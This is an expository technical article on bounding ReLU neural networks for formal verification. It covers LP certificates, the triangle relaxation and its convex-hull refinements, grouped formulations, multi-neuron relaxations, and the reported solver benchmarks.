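An LP bound can come with a proof that others can check without trusting the solver. Every upper bound from a linear program follows from multiplying each constraint by a suitable non-negative number and adding the results. LP solvers compute these numbers, called dual multipliers, along with the bound. Gokavarapu proposes writing them as fractions and checking the sum in exact arithmetic.

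Consider a unit with g = −2x − 1/5, where x is between 0 and 1. To prove that it is always inactive, take these two constraints:

- −x ≤ 0, with multiplier 2
- g + 2x ≤ −1/5, with multiplier 1

Multiplying and adding cancels x and leaves g ≤ −1/5. The checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative, that the left-hand sides add up to g, and that the right-hand sides add up to no more than the claimed bound. The proof holds even if the solver used rounded arithmetic to find the multipliers.

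The method also works for triangles. Another of Gokavarapu's examples has two units, with g₁ = x₁ − 3/4 and g₂ = x₂ − 3/4, and inputs between 0 and 1. Here H = 1/4 and H̄ = 3/4, so the top sides of the triangles are h₁ ≤ x₁/4 and h₂ ≤ x₂/4. Adding these to a quarter of x₁ ≤ 1 and a quarter of x₂ ≤ 1 gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1/2, which is a proof of safety if the requirement is that the two outputs never add up to more than 1/2.

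Gokavarapu shows that suitable fractions always exist when the weights and constraints are themselves fractions and the linear program has a finite maximum. Rounding a solver's multipliers may leave a small mismatch on the left-hand side. A verifier can remove this mismatch by adding multiples of the limits on individual variables, which makes the bound slightly looser. In a deep network, the verifier must also certify the layers in order, because the triangles in each linear program depend on the constants from earlier layers.

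For a MILP bound, the verifier needs a certificate for every case the solver discarded. In one example, the solver has established that h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1/8, and a violation would require h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1/3. Adding the three inequalities gives 0 ≤ −1/12, which is impossible, so the case contains no violation. Gokavarapu proves that a contradiction of this kind never needs more than d + 1 constraints, where d is the number of variables. Each certificate can therefore be short, but the number of certificates still grows with the number of discarded cases.

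### Choosing bounds for a given problem

The number of times someone will use the constants often settles the choice. Suppose method B spends more time than method A on bounds but saves time on every later solve. B pays off once the number of solves exceeds

(extra time on bounds) / (time saved per solve)

An oil-production problem from Grimstad and Andersson gives realistic values. The task is to route the flow from eight wells to produce as much oil as possible. Ten networks approximate the physics of the wells and pipelines. Pressure limits at the end of the pipelines restrict the networks' outputs, so bounds from a model of the whole network are tighter here.

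In the version with shallow networks, computing exact bounds from the earlier layers took 19 seconds, and solving the main problem then took 2,383 seconds. Computing exact bounds from the whole network took 613 seconds but cut the time for the main problem to 20 seconds, so it was faster overall even for a single solve. With interval or LP bounds, the solver didn't finish within an hour.

The version with deep networks was harder. With whole-network bounds limited to 60 seconds each, tightening took 3,543 seconds and solving the main problem took 57. Removing the limit raised the tightening time to 10,161 seconds and cut the main solve to 5. The extra 6,618 seconds of tightening saves 52 seconds per solve, so removing the limit reduces the total time only from the 128th solve onwards. With any of the looser bounds, the solver found no workable plan within an hour.

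The constants can be reused only while the allowed inputs and output limits stay within those used to compute them. An oil company that re-plans production every day may meet this condition. A verifier that checks thousands of images usually can't benefit from reuse, because each image has its own small box of inputs, and constants that cover all the boxes are too loose. For that task, a sensible default is to compute new intervals for each image, then LP bounds on the units that remain undecided.

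Grimstad and Andersson judged the mixed-integer model unsuitable for networks with thousands of hidden units, although Tjeng and colleagues had used it on much larger ones. A network that replaces a physical model has to work over its whole range of inputs instead of a small box, which leaves far fewer of its units stable.

For a shallow network of up to about a hundred units, interval bounds are often enough, since the solver tightens them before it starts solving. LP bounds are the natural next step for larger networks with a few hidden layers. In networks of around ten layers, MILP bounds with a short time limit are worth trying on the later layers, where LP bounds are loosest. If many units in those layers are still unstable and the solver makes no progress, retraining with a penalty on large weights is likely to help more than further tightening.

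## Is the triangle still the tightest set when the unit's inputs are considered?

The triangle is usually not the tightest set for a unit with two or more inputs. It is the convex hull of the pairs (g, h), and g combines all the inputs into a single number. If x is the full list of the unit's inputs, the hull of the pairs (x, h) is a smaller set. Describing this hull exactly takes many extra variables or a huge number of inequalities, so most practical methods use only part of the description.

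### Different inputs with the same g

For the earlier unit g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the top side of the triangle with tight constants is h ≤ 0.25g + 0.375. Substituting for g gives h ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂).

Anderson and colleagues use this unit to show that a tighter relaxation exists. Its output also satisfies two other limits:

h ≤ 0.5x₁,  h ≤ 0.5x₂

The first limit, h ≤ 0.5x₁, holds when the unit is inactive because h is then 0 and x₁ is never negative. When the unit is active, h = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5. Since x₂ is at most 1, h is at most x₁ − 0.5, which is at most 0.5x₁ because x₁ is also at most 1. The second limit follows in the same way. The triangle's limit is the average of these two, so it is looser than the smaller one wherever x₁ and x₂ differ.

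| Input | g | True output | Cap from the hull of (x, h) | Cap from the triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The inputs in the second and third rows both give g = −0.5, so the triangle has the same cap for both. The input (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the outputs are 0 and 0.5, so every convex relaxation has to allow an output of 0.25 there. But (1, 0) is a corner of the square and doesn't lie between any other allowed inputs, so a convex relaxation can be exact there.

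This is consistent with the earlier proof that the triangle is the smallest convex set in the (g, h) plane. The hull of (x, h) is a three-dimensional solid, and projecting it onto that plane gives the whole triangle. The triangle's limits, applied to x₁, x₂ and h, describe a larger solid, and the hull has 7/11 (about 64%) of that solid's volume.

The extra volume can make a proof fail. Suppose the next layer computes y = 2h − x₂, and a verifier has to show that y never exceeds 0.25. The limit h ≤ 0.5x₂ gives y ≤ 0, which is the true maximum. The triangle gives only y ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is 0.5 at (1, 0), so the proof fails.

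### A gap that grows without limit

A second example from Anderson and colleagues has an even number of inputs n, each between −γ and γ, and g is their sum. Both big-M constants are then γn. At the input (γ, −γ, …, γ, −γ), the terms cancel, so g = 0. The triangle allows outputs up to γn/2 there, but the hull of (x, h) allows only 0 because this input is a corner of the box. With 100 inputs between −1 and 1, the triangle's upper bound at this input is 50 too high.

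The gap also grows as the box gets wider with n fixed at 2. But it is always half of H, so the triangle gets no worse relative to the unit's largest output.

The triangle does badly at the corners of the input box. Its top side meets the graph only at the smallest and largest values of g. If every weight is non-zero, g reaches each of those values at only one corner, so the triangle is exact at two of the 2ⁿ corners. The hull of (x, h) is exact at all of them. This matters for the fast verifiers because their backward substitution ends at a corner of the box.

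If a unit has only one input, the triangle is still the convex hull. When g = wx + b and w isn't zero, each value of g comes from exactly one x, so replacing g with x only shifts and rescales the triangle.

### Finding the cap at a given input

The hull's lower limits are still h ≥ 0 and h ≥ g. For the upper limit, *Tightening convex relaxations of trained neural networks* (Carrasco and Muñoz, 2024) restates a formula that Tawarmalani, Richard and Xiong published in 2013. The formula applies when all the weights are positive and every input ranges from 0 to 1. Shifting and rescaling the inputs, and reversing those with negative weights, puts any box into this form.

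The calculation starts with every input at 0 and switches the inputs to 1 one at a time, in decreasing order of their actual values. It multiplies each increase in the unit's output by the actual value of the input just switched, then adds up the results.

Take the unit g = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 at the input (0.5, 1, 0.25):

| Input switched to 1 | Output before | Output after | Increase × actual value |
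|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| x₃ | 1 | 2 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 |

If any of the outputs had started above zero, the formula would also add the starting value. Here the cap is 0.75, while the triangle allows 1.125 and the real output is 0.25.

The formula expresses the input as a weighted average of corners and takes the same weighted average of the unit's outputs at those corners. Many sets of corners average to the same input, but switching the inputs to 1 in this order gives the highest average output, because an input adds at least as much to the output when other inputs are already at 1 as when they are at 0.

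The upper limit depends only on the corners because the unit's output is a convex function of its inputs. Some entire networks are also convex functions of their inputs. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) builds the tightest upper limit for such a network over a box from its values at the corners. The size of the construction depends mainly on the number of inputs rather than units. The construction doesn't carry over to general ReLU networks, for which the paper calls tight upper limits an open problem.

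### Copying the inputs

A mixed-integer model can describe the hull exactly by splitting the input x into two parts, p and q. Let w be the list of weights, and suppose x lies between L and U:

x = p + q,  h = w·p + bz
w·p + bz ≥ 0,  w·q + b(1 − z) ≤ 0
Lz ≤ p ≤ Uz,  L(1 − z) ≤ q ≤ U(1 − z)

When z = 1, the last constraint makes q zero, so p = x and h = g. When z = 0, p and h are both zero. For a fractional z, p/z is an input at which the unit is active and q/(1 − z) is one at which it is inactive (or exactly on the border). The pair (x, h) is then a weighted average of two points on the graph, so it belongs to the hull.

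For the unit g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 at (1, 0), p₂ and q₂ are non-negative and sum to 0, so p₂ = 0. Since p₁ is at most z, h is at most z − 1.5z = −0.5z. Because h can't be negative, both z and h must be 0, which is correct because g = −0.5 at this point.

Anderson and colleagues call this the extended formulation and note that it is ideal. But it is large, because every unit needs its own copy of all its inputs. For a network with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 ReLUs, the big-M model has 984 continuous variables and the extended formulation has 89,384. They add that such formulations tend to take longer to solve than one would expect from their tightness.

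### One inequality for every subset of inputs

The main result of Anderson and colleagues is an ideal formulation that needs no copies. It uses only x, h and the usual 0-1 variable z. For each input, let uᵢ be the end of its range that makes wᵢxᵢ largest and lᵢ the end that makes it smallest. For every subset I of the inputs, the formulation contains the inequality

h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − z)) [i in I] + Σ wᵢuᵢz [i not in I] + bz

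This comes from the extended formulation, where h is the sum of the terms wᵢpᵢ, plus bz, and each term has two upper bounds. The range of p gives wᵢpᵢ ≤ wᵢuᵢz. The range of q gives wᵢpᵢ ≤ wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ(1 − z)), because qᵢ = xᵢ − pᵢ. Each subset I corresponds to one choice between these bounds for every input.

The big-M model uses only two of the subsets. The empty subset gives h ≤ Hz, and the full one gives h ≤ g + H̄(1 − z). For the unit with two inputs, the complete family is:

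- h ≤ 0.5z, from the empty subset
- h ≤ x₁ − 0.5z, from {1}
- h ≤ x₂ − 0.5z, from {2}
- h ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5z, from {1, 2}

Adding the first and third gives 2h ≤ x₂, which is the limit h ≤ 0.5x₂ from before.

A unit with n inputs has 2ⁿ such inequalities, or about 10²³⁶ for a unit that takes all 784 pixels of a digit image as input. Anderson and colleagues prove that none of them is redundant when the unit is unstable and every weight is non-zero. A solver can't store them all, but it can add them as needed. It starts with the big-M model, solves the relaxation, adds an inequality that the solution violates, and solves again. These added inequalities are called cuts.

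Finding the most violated inequality takes one comparison per input. An index i belongs in I if, at the current solution, the limit that contains xᵢ is smaller than the other limit. Choosing the smaller limit for every input makes the right-hand side as small as possible.

Suppose the solver has returned x = (1, 0), h = 0.25 and z = 0.5, which the big-M relaxation allows:

1. For the first input, the limits are x₁ = 1 and z = 0.5. The second is smaller, so 1 stays out of I.
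2. For the second input, they are x₂ = 0 and z = 0.5. The first is smaller, so 2 goes into I.
3. The subset {2} gives h ≤ x₂ − 0.5z, which is −0.25 at this solution. The solution has h = 0.25, so it violates the inequality by 0.5.

After the solver adds this cut, an input of (1, 0) forces z and h to be 0, so this single inequality closes the gap at that corner.

The formulation assumes that the inputs form a box, which isn't always the best description. A network that reads DNA may represent each position in the sequence by four numbers, one for each possible base, with exactly one equal to 1 and the others equal to 0. If a unit adds the four numbers for one position and subtracts 1.5, g is always −0.5, so the unit is always inactive. Over the box, though, g ranges from −1.5 to 2.5. Anderson and colleagues derive a corresponding family of inequalities for this kind of input, and the search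 still takes linear time. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) proves a similar result for networks whose units output only one of two values. Its description of the hull also has one inequality for every subset of the inputs.

### What the cuts gained

Anderson and colleagues verified a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs, using ε = 0.1 and a limit of 30 minutes per problem. They trained one version normally and another with a penalty on large weights, and tested each on 100 problems. The table gives average times, calculated to limit the effect of a few very slow problems.

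| Method | Normal training | Training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Big-M with the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |
| Big-M with the solver's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1,120 s |
| Big-M without cuts | 1,800 s (no problem finished) | 1,646 s |

On the normally trained network, big-M with the solver's own cuts failed to finish 79 of the 100 problems. The extended formulation failed on 19, so its tighter relaxation helped despite the formulation's size. The penalty made 73% of the units stable, compared with 28% under normal training. Both big-M methods with cuts became much faster as a result, but the extended formulation didn't.

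These results date from 2018 to 2020 and used an older version of Gurobi on a network that was small even then. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) still presents the big-M and extended formulations as the alternatives for a single ReLU. It adds that leading verifiers now combine fast linear bounds with case splitting and, in some versions, cuts, instead of relying solely on compact mixed-integer models.

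### A version for fast verifiers

Methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN work without 0-1 variables, so Tjandraatmadja and colleagues describe the hull in terms of x and h alone.

Their inequalities follow from the value of g at certain corners. Let ℓ(I) be the value of g when the inputs in I are at their low ends lᵢ and the others are at their high ends uᵢ. The description uses every pair of a subset I and a further input k for which ℓ(I) is at least zero but moving k to its low end as well makes g negative. Each pair gives

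h ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − lᵢ) [i in I] + ℓ(I)(xₖ − lₖ)/(uₖ − lₖ)

The unit g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 equals 0.5 when both inputs are high and −0.5 when exactly one is low. The only pairs are the empty subset with k = 1 and with k = 2, which give h ≤ 0.5x₁ and h ≤ 0.5x₂.

The number of inequalities can again be very large. A unit with 20 inputs has between 20 and 1,847,560. An algorithm can still find the most violated one quickly. It sorts the inputs by how far each is from its low end, as a share of its range. It then moves them to their low ends in that order, smallest share first, until the next move would make g negative. The input that would make g negative is k. A version that avoids sorting takes linear time.

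The paper turns this search into a fast verifier called FastC2V. The earlier example, with y = 2h − x₂, shows how it works:

1. Start with the top side of the triangle, h ≤ 0.25(x₁ + x₂). Substituting gives y ≤ 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, so the bound is 0.5, at the input (1, 0).
2. Run forwards from that input using the same line, which gives h = 0.25.
3. Search for a violated inequality at x = (1, 0), h = 0.25. The search returns h ≤ 0.5x₂.
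4. Replace the old line with this one and substitute again. The bound is now y ≤ x₂ − x₂ = 0, the true maximum.

The new line is looser than the old one at some points. At (0, 1), it allows an output of 0.5, while the old line allows 0.25. Replacing a line can therefore make the bound worse, so the method keeps the best bound from all its passes.

A second method, OptC2V, starts with the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable unit and adds violated inequalities in three rounds. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both methods on the first 1,000 images of two standard collections, excluding those each network misclassified. The table shows how many images each method verified for four of their seven networks, and the average time per image. The last column counts the images for which a search found no adversarial example, so no verifier could verify more.

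| Network | DeepPoly | FastC2V | LP with triangles | OptC2V | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 6 × 100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (8.7 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| Digits, 9 × 200 | 259 (5.6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| Digits, large convolutional | 652 (7.4 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| Colour photos, small convolutional | 359 (2.8 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

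FastC2V verified more images than the linear program with triangles on six of the seven networks, usually in much less time. A single well-chosen line per unit can exceed the limit that Salman and colleagues proved for triangle-based methods, because the line depends on the unit's separate inputs. However, on the first two networks in the table, even OptC2V verified only a little over half of the images that might be robust.

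### Grouping the inputs

*Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* presents models that lie between the small big-M model and the exact hull. They divide a unit's inputs into N groups and treat each group's weighted sum as a single input. The extended formulation then needs N extra variables per unit instead of one for every input.

With one group, the only sum is the full weighted sum, and the model is as tight as big-M. With one group per input, the model gives the exact hull. Splitting a group always makes the relaxation strictly tighter. A model with N groups corresponds to the inequalities of Anderson and colleagues for the 2ᴺ subsets of inputs that do not divide any group.

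The choice of groups matters as well as their number. For the unit g = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2 at the input (0.5, 1, 0.25), the caps on h are:

| Groups | Cap on h |
|---|---|
| All three inputs together | 1.125 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 1 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 0.917 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 0.833 |
| Each input separately | 0.75 |

The best grouping differs from point to point, so the grouping rule has to work well on average. The paper's rule sorts the inputs by weight and splits the list into equal-sized groups, which puts inputs with similar weights together. In the paper's experiments, this worked better than random groups or groups that mixed large and small weights.

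The next table shows how many problems Gurobi solved within an hour. In the first two rows, Gurobi searches for the most damaging change to an image. The third row is ordinary verification, and in the last row Gurobi searches for the smallest change that makes the network choose a given wrong class.

| Task | Big-M | 2 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst change, digits, 2 × 100 units | 38 | 59 | 48 |
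| Worst change, colour photos, 2 × 100 units | 62 | 69 | 85 |
| Verification, colour photos, larger convolutional network | 40 | 72 | 35 |
| Smallest change, digits, 2 × 50 units | 52 | 93 | 89 |

Overall, the grouped models solved 25% more problems than big-M and were 2.2 times as fast on the problems that both solved. More groups didn't always help. In the third row, four groups did worse than big-M. On the network in the second row, results got worse from about seven groups onwards. The extra variables make each case slower to process, which can outweigh the benefit of a tighter relaxation.

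Grouping also makes it possible to tighten the bounds on each group's sum. A linear program can find the range of that sum, and this range reflects dependencies between the inputs that a hull computed over a box does not capture.

### Other activation functions

Carrasco and Muñoz extend the exact hull to many other activation functions, including S-shaped ones such as tanh. An S-shaped function curves upwards and then flattens out. Over an interval, its tightest upper bound is a straight line from the left end of the curve to what they call the tie point, and the curve itself after that.

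With several inputs, the upper limit has three cases. Again, assume positive weights and inputs between 0 and 1, and compute the tie point over the full range of g:

- If g is at or beyond the tie point, the upper limit is the function itself.
- If g is below the tie point, scale the input up until its largest entry is 1. If this takes g to the tie point or beyond, the upper limit is the value on the straight line.
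- If g is still below the tie point after scaling, fix the largest entry at 1. This leaves a problem with one input fewer. Solve it, then follow a straight line from that point back towards the corner where all the inputs are 0.

The third case may repeat, but each repetition removes an input, so a unit with n inputs needs at most n one-dimensional calculations. For an unstable ReLU, the tie point is always the right end of the range, so the third case applies almost everywhere. For example, with g = x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, the point (0.8, 0.4) scales to (1, 0.5). Fixing x₁ = 1 leaves max(0, x₂ − 0.5), whose upper limit at x₂ = 0.5 is 0.25. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 0.2, which matches the limit 0.5x₂ at the original point.

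### Does the exact hull save time?

In *Deterministic global optimization with trained neural networks*, Witte, Lüthje and colleagues tested this method in MAiNGO, their open-source solver. They compared the exact hull of a whole unit with the usual approach, which relaxes the activation function over the range of g. In one test, they minimised the output of networks that imitate a wavy surface.

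The two versions of the study differ on whether the exact hull saves computing time. In April 2025, Witte and colleagues reported that it slightly reduced the number of cases the solver explored in deeper networks but took more computing time at every network size. They attributed the extra time to the one-dimensional calculations, up to n per unit. In the latest version, from 2026, the exact hull takes about the same time or less. It is 9.7% faster on tanh networks with six hidden layers and 34% faster on networks with two layers of 60 units. With the SELU activation function, it is 70% faster on six-layer networks.

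On the tanh networks, the number of cases falls by at most 3.4%, so the reversal must come mostly from the time spent on each case. Between the two versions, the team changed the solver release, the computer and the software that trained the networks. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the implementation.

In both versions, the fastest option is the usual approach combined with a procedure that narrows the ranges of intermediate values. This procedure cut the time and the number of cases by up to a factor of 100 in the deepest network. It helps the usual approach more than the exact hull, because the usual approach has a separate range for g that the procedure can narrow, while the exact hull uses only the ranges of the inputs. In the latest version, when both approaches use the procedure, the exact hull takes 9.1% longer on a model of an energy-storage plant.

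The second-layer ReLU unit from earlier, with g = h₁ + h₂ − 1, shows how much the range of g can matter. Its inputs h₁ and h₂ each range from 0 to 2, but their sum never exceeds 2. At h₁ = h₂ = 1, the exact hull over the box allows an output of 1.5 because it includes the unreachable corner (2, 2), where the output would be 3. The triangle with the tightest constants, H = H̄ = 1, allows only 1, which is the unit's real output.

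In this example, the triangle is at least as tight as the box's hull at every point the network can reach. It matches the hull of (h₁, h₂, h) over those points, where the upper limit is (h₁ + h₂)/2. With the interval constant H = 3 instead, the box's hull is at least as tight as the triangle everywhere. Both sets of limits are valid, so a verifier with enough compute can use tight constants and the multi-input cuts together.

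## Do tight bounds on every unit make the whole network's bound tight?

Even if a verifier has the exact range of every pre-activation value and uses the smallest triangle for every unstable unit, its bound on the network's output can still be loose. This is because the units in a layer depend on the same inputs, but separate triangles don't capture which outputs can occur together. In a large 2019 experiment, even the best triangle-based bounds left a wide gap on most of the networks tested. Newer methods narrow the gap by relaxing several units jointly, by tracking products of values, or by splitting the problem into cases.

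### Two exact triangles and a false total

In the earlier two-layer example, the first-layer units are h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), with inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum of h₁ + h₂ is 2, but the linear program gives 3, at the input (1, 0) with h₁ = h₂ = 1.5, even though each triangle is the exact convex hull of its unit over [−2, 2].

Each output of 1.5 is justified on its own. For the first unit, the point (g₁, h₁) = (1, 1.5) is an average of two points on the graph, with weight 3/4 on (2, 2) and 1/4 on (−2, 0). The unit produces those points at inputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The second unit needs the same weights on its two points, but produces them at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A total of 3 would require an average that puts three-quarters of its weight on (1, 1) and three-quarters on (1, −1), which is impossible. The linear program still allows a total of 3 because each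 triangle constrains only its own unit's g and h.

If both units had to use the same average of inputs, h₁ + h₂ could never exceed 2, since it is at most 2 at every input. The convex hull of the whole computation would therefore give the exact answer, but combining the hulls of the separate units gives a larger set.

The pairs (g₁, g₂) that the network can produce form a diamond with corners at (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). The separate ranges of g₁ and g₂ allow every point in the square around it, which has twice the area. The linear program keeps the pair inside the diamond because it includes the equations that compute g₁ and g₂ from the inputs. But the triangles have to be valid over the whole square, including the corner (2, 2), where both units would output 2.

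Salman and colleagues note that in networks with two or more hidden layers, the relaxation is always strictly larger than the convex hull of the network's computations, even with the tightest possible ranges. The example shows that the relaxation can also be strictly larger with a single hidden layer.

### Triangles everywhere, at a cost of 22 CPU-years

In 2019, Salman and colleagues measured how much this matters in practice. They computed the tightest LP bounds for every hidden unit, then solved a final linear program for each wrong class. The experiments used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes.

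They compared the results with those from Wong and Kolter's much faster method, which fixes the slopes of the lower lines in advance, and from the exact MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which they ran with a one-hour time limit. The table shows the resulting bounds on the robust error of several digit classifiers. The robust error is the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as they are or after some allowed change.

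| Hidden layers | Training | ε | True error, from MILP | Upper limit, tightest LP bounds | Upper limit, Wong and Kolter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| 1 | Adversarial | 0.1 | 14.36% to 30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| 2 | Normal | 0.02 | 10.16% to 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| 2 | With the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| 2 | With the relaxation | 0.3 | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

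Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has altered. For the network in the first row, the bounds that take more computation lowered the limit on the error by almost ten percentage points, but this closed only 18% to 26% of the gap to the true error. The MILP solver ran out of time on some images, so it gives only a range for the true error.

The ranges in this experiment were the tightest that linear programs can provide, which may be wider than the exact ranges. In a network with two hidden layers, loose ranges in the second layer could account for part of the gap. Loose ranges can't explain the gap in the network with one hidden layer, because its inputs form a box, so the ranges of its hidden units are exact and every triangle is the true hull. The limit is still 60.14%, about twice the highest possible value of the true error.

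The last two rows show that training can make the gap small. For networks trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, even the limit that takes little compute is fairly close to the true value. But this training can reduce accuracy. The network trained for ε = 0.3 misclassifies 39% of the unaltered images, compared with 4% for the one trained for ε = 0.1.

A second experiment searched for the largest change that each method could prove harmless, using ten images from each of two collections. For digit classifiers with normal or adversarial training, an attack succeeded only at changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the proven limit. For classifiers of small colour photos, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2. Some of this gap may be due to the attack's weakness, since a better one might have succeeded with a smaller change.

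Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness. The triangles use a separate range for each unit, which discards relationships between units in the same layer. The ranges come from relaxations of earlier layers, so errors build up with depth. Every unstable unit also adds some error. Exact MILP ranges would remove only the second source.

### No network for the maximum has exact triangle bounds

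A single unstable unit is enough to cause the problem. The larger of two numbers can be written as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂)

With both inputs between 0 and 1, the unit's g ranges from −1 to 1, and the top side of its triangle is h ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5. Adding x₂ gives an upper limit of 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5 on the network's output. This limit reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the output's true maximum is 1. The unit's range is exact, but the network adds x₂ to h, which also depends on x₂, and the triangle does not account for this shared dependence.

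Switching to a different network that computes the same function cannot always make the bound tight. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) allows triangles to give the exact range of the output over every box of inputs. The result is surprising because the range is easy to find directly. The maximum never falls when an input rises, so its range over a box runs from its value at the lowest corner to its value at the highest.

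Exact bounds are easier to get for functions of one input. Baader and colleagues show that every convex or non-decreasing piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces can be computed by a network whose triangle bounds are exact. Non-decreasing functions also have networks with exact interval bounds, but some convex functions do not. The paper also shows that joint relaxations of several units can give exact bounds for all piecewise linear functions of one input, but leaves open whether triangle bounds can.

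The barrier applies only to exact bounds, so it doesn't rule out useful ones. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier proof that every continuous function on a bounded region can be approximated by a ReLU network whose interval bounds are as close to exact as desired, though such a network may be impractically large or hard to train.

Relaxing the unit together with x₂ solves the problem for the maximum. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, show that every point in this joint hull satisfies h ≤ 1 − x₂, so the output x₂ + h is at most 1. The same method works for any number of inputs by taking the maximum of the first two, then the maximum of that result and the next input, and so on.

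Mao and colleagues also prove, more generally, that for any network and any fixed convex polytope of inputs, some equivalent network has exact bounds under joint hulls of whole layers. Their proof adds units that clip the output to its true range, which they acknowledge must be known in advance.

Clipping would make even interval arithmetic exact. If u is the true maximum of an output y over the input region, then u − max(0, u − y) equals y throughout that region, and its computed upper bound can't exceed u, however loose the bounds on y are. This doesn't contradict the result of Baader and colleagues, which requires one network to have exact bounds on every box. The example of the maximum is therefore better evidence for joint relaxations than the general theorem is.

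### Bounding several units together

In the two-unit example, a joint bound can limit the quantity h₁ + h₂ − (g₁ + g₂)/2. The triangles limit h₁ − g₁/2 and h₂ − g₂/2 to 1 each, so they allow a total of 2. Checking the four combinations of active and inactive units gives a better limit:

- If both units are active, the quantity equals (g₁ + g₂)/2 = x₁.
- If only the first is active, it equals (g₁ − g₂)/2 = x₂.
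- If only the second is active, it equals −x₂.
- If neither is active, it equals −x₁.

All four are at most 1, so h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + (g₁ + g₂)/2 = 1 + x₁, and so the total is at most 2, the true maximum. The improvement depends on g₁ and g₂ coming from the same inputs. If the pair could be anywhere in the square, the quantity would reach 2 at (2, 2), and the joint bound would not improve on the triangles.

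The hull in each unit's separate inputs also gives a maximum of 2 here, but it is looser elsewhere. At (0, 0) it allows a total of 2, while the joint bound allows 1.

Joint bounds are expensive because k units have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states and a layer contains a huge number of possible groups. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only a few units at a time. Their method works as follows:

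1. Find a range for every unit with the fast method DeepPoly.
2. Score each unstable unit by how much fixing its state would affect the output bounds, and choose the layer with the highest total score.
3. Take the two or three highest-scoring units in that layer and bound sums and differences of their values, as in the example above.
4. Add these bounds to linear programs that tighten the ranges throughout the network.

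The method repeats these steps up to ten times before the verifier, Marabou, starts splitting the problem into cases. From then on Marabou uses only DeepPoly, because repeating the joint calculation in every case would take too long.

The next table shows how many robustness questions Marabou settled with each of three ways of computing the initial bounds, given a limit of 235 minutes per question. All the networks classify handwritten digits. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small number instead of setting them to zero.

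| Network | Questions | Single units | Two or three units | Nearly all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

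One network accounts for 65 of the 99 additional answers. Only two of the networks contain ordinary ReLUs. On one, the partial method settled no more questions than single-unit bounds did. On the other, it settled almost three times as many, but joint bounds for nearly all units settled even more. The experiment shows that a few well-chosen joint bounds can be worth computing, although it provides little evidence about purely ReLU networks.

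### Why joint hulls of whole layers can still fail

With unlimited computing power, a verifier could relax every layer as a single object. Mao and colleagues prove that this still doesn't always give exact bounds. Their example has two inputs between −1 and 1 and two first-layer units, with

g₁ = −x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5,  g₂ = −x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5

The rest of the network computes |h₁ − 1| + |h₂ − 1|, using four more ReLUs. When both first-layer units are active, h₁ + h₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. When either unit is inactive, it outputs 0 and its term equals 1, so the output is again at least 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

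The first layer produces (h₁, h₂) = (2, 0) at the input (−1, −1) and (0, 2) at (−1, 1). Every convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), which the network never produces. The output at (1, 1) would be 0, so the relaxation's minimum is 0. Even the exact hull of the later layers can't remove this point, because that hull must cover every point the relaxed first layer allows.

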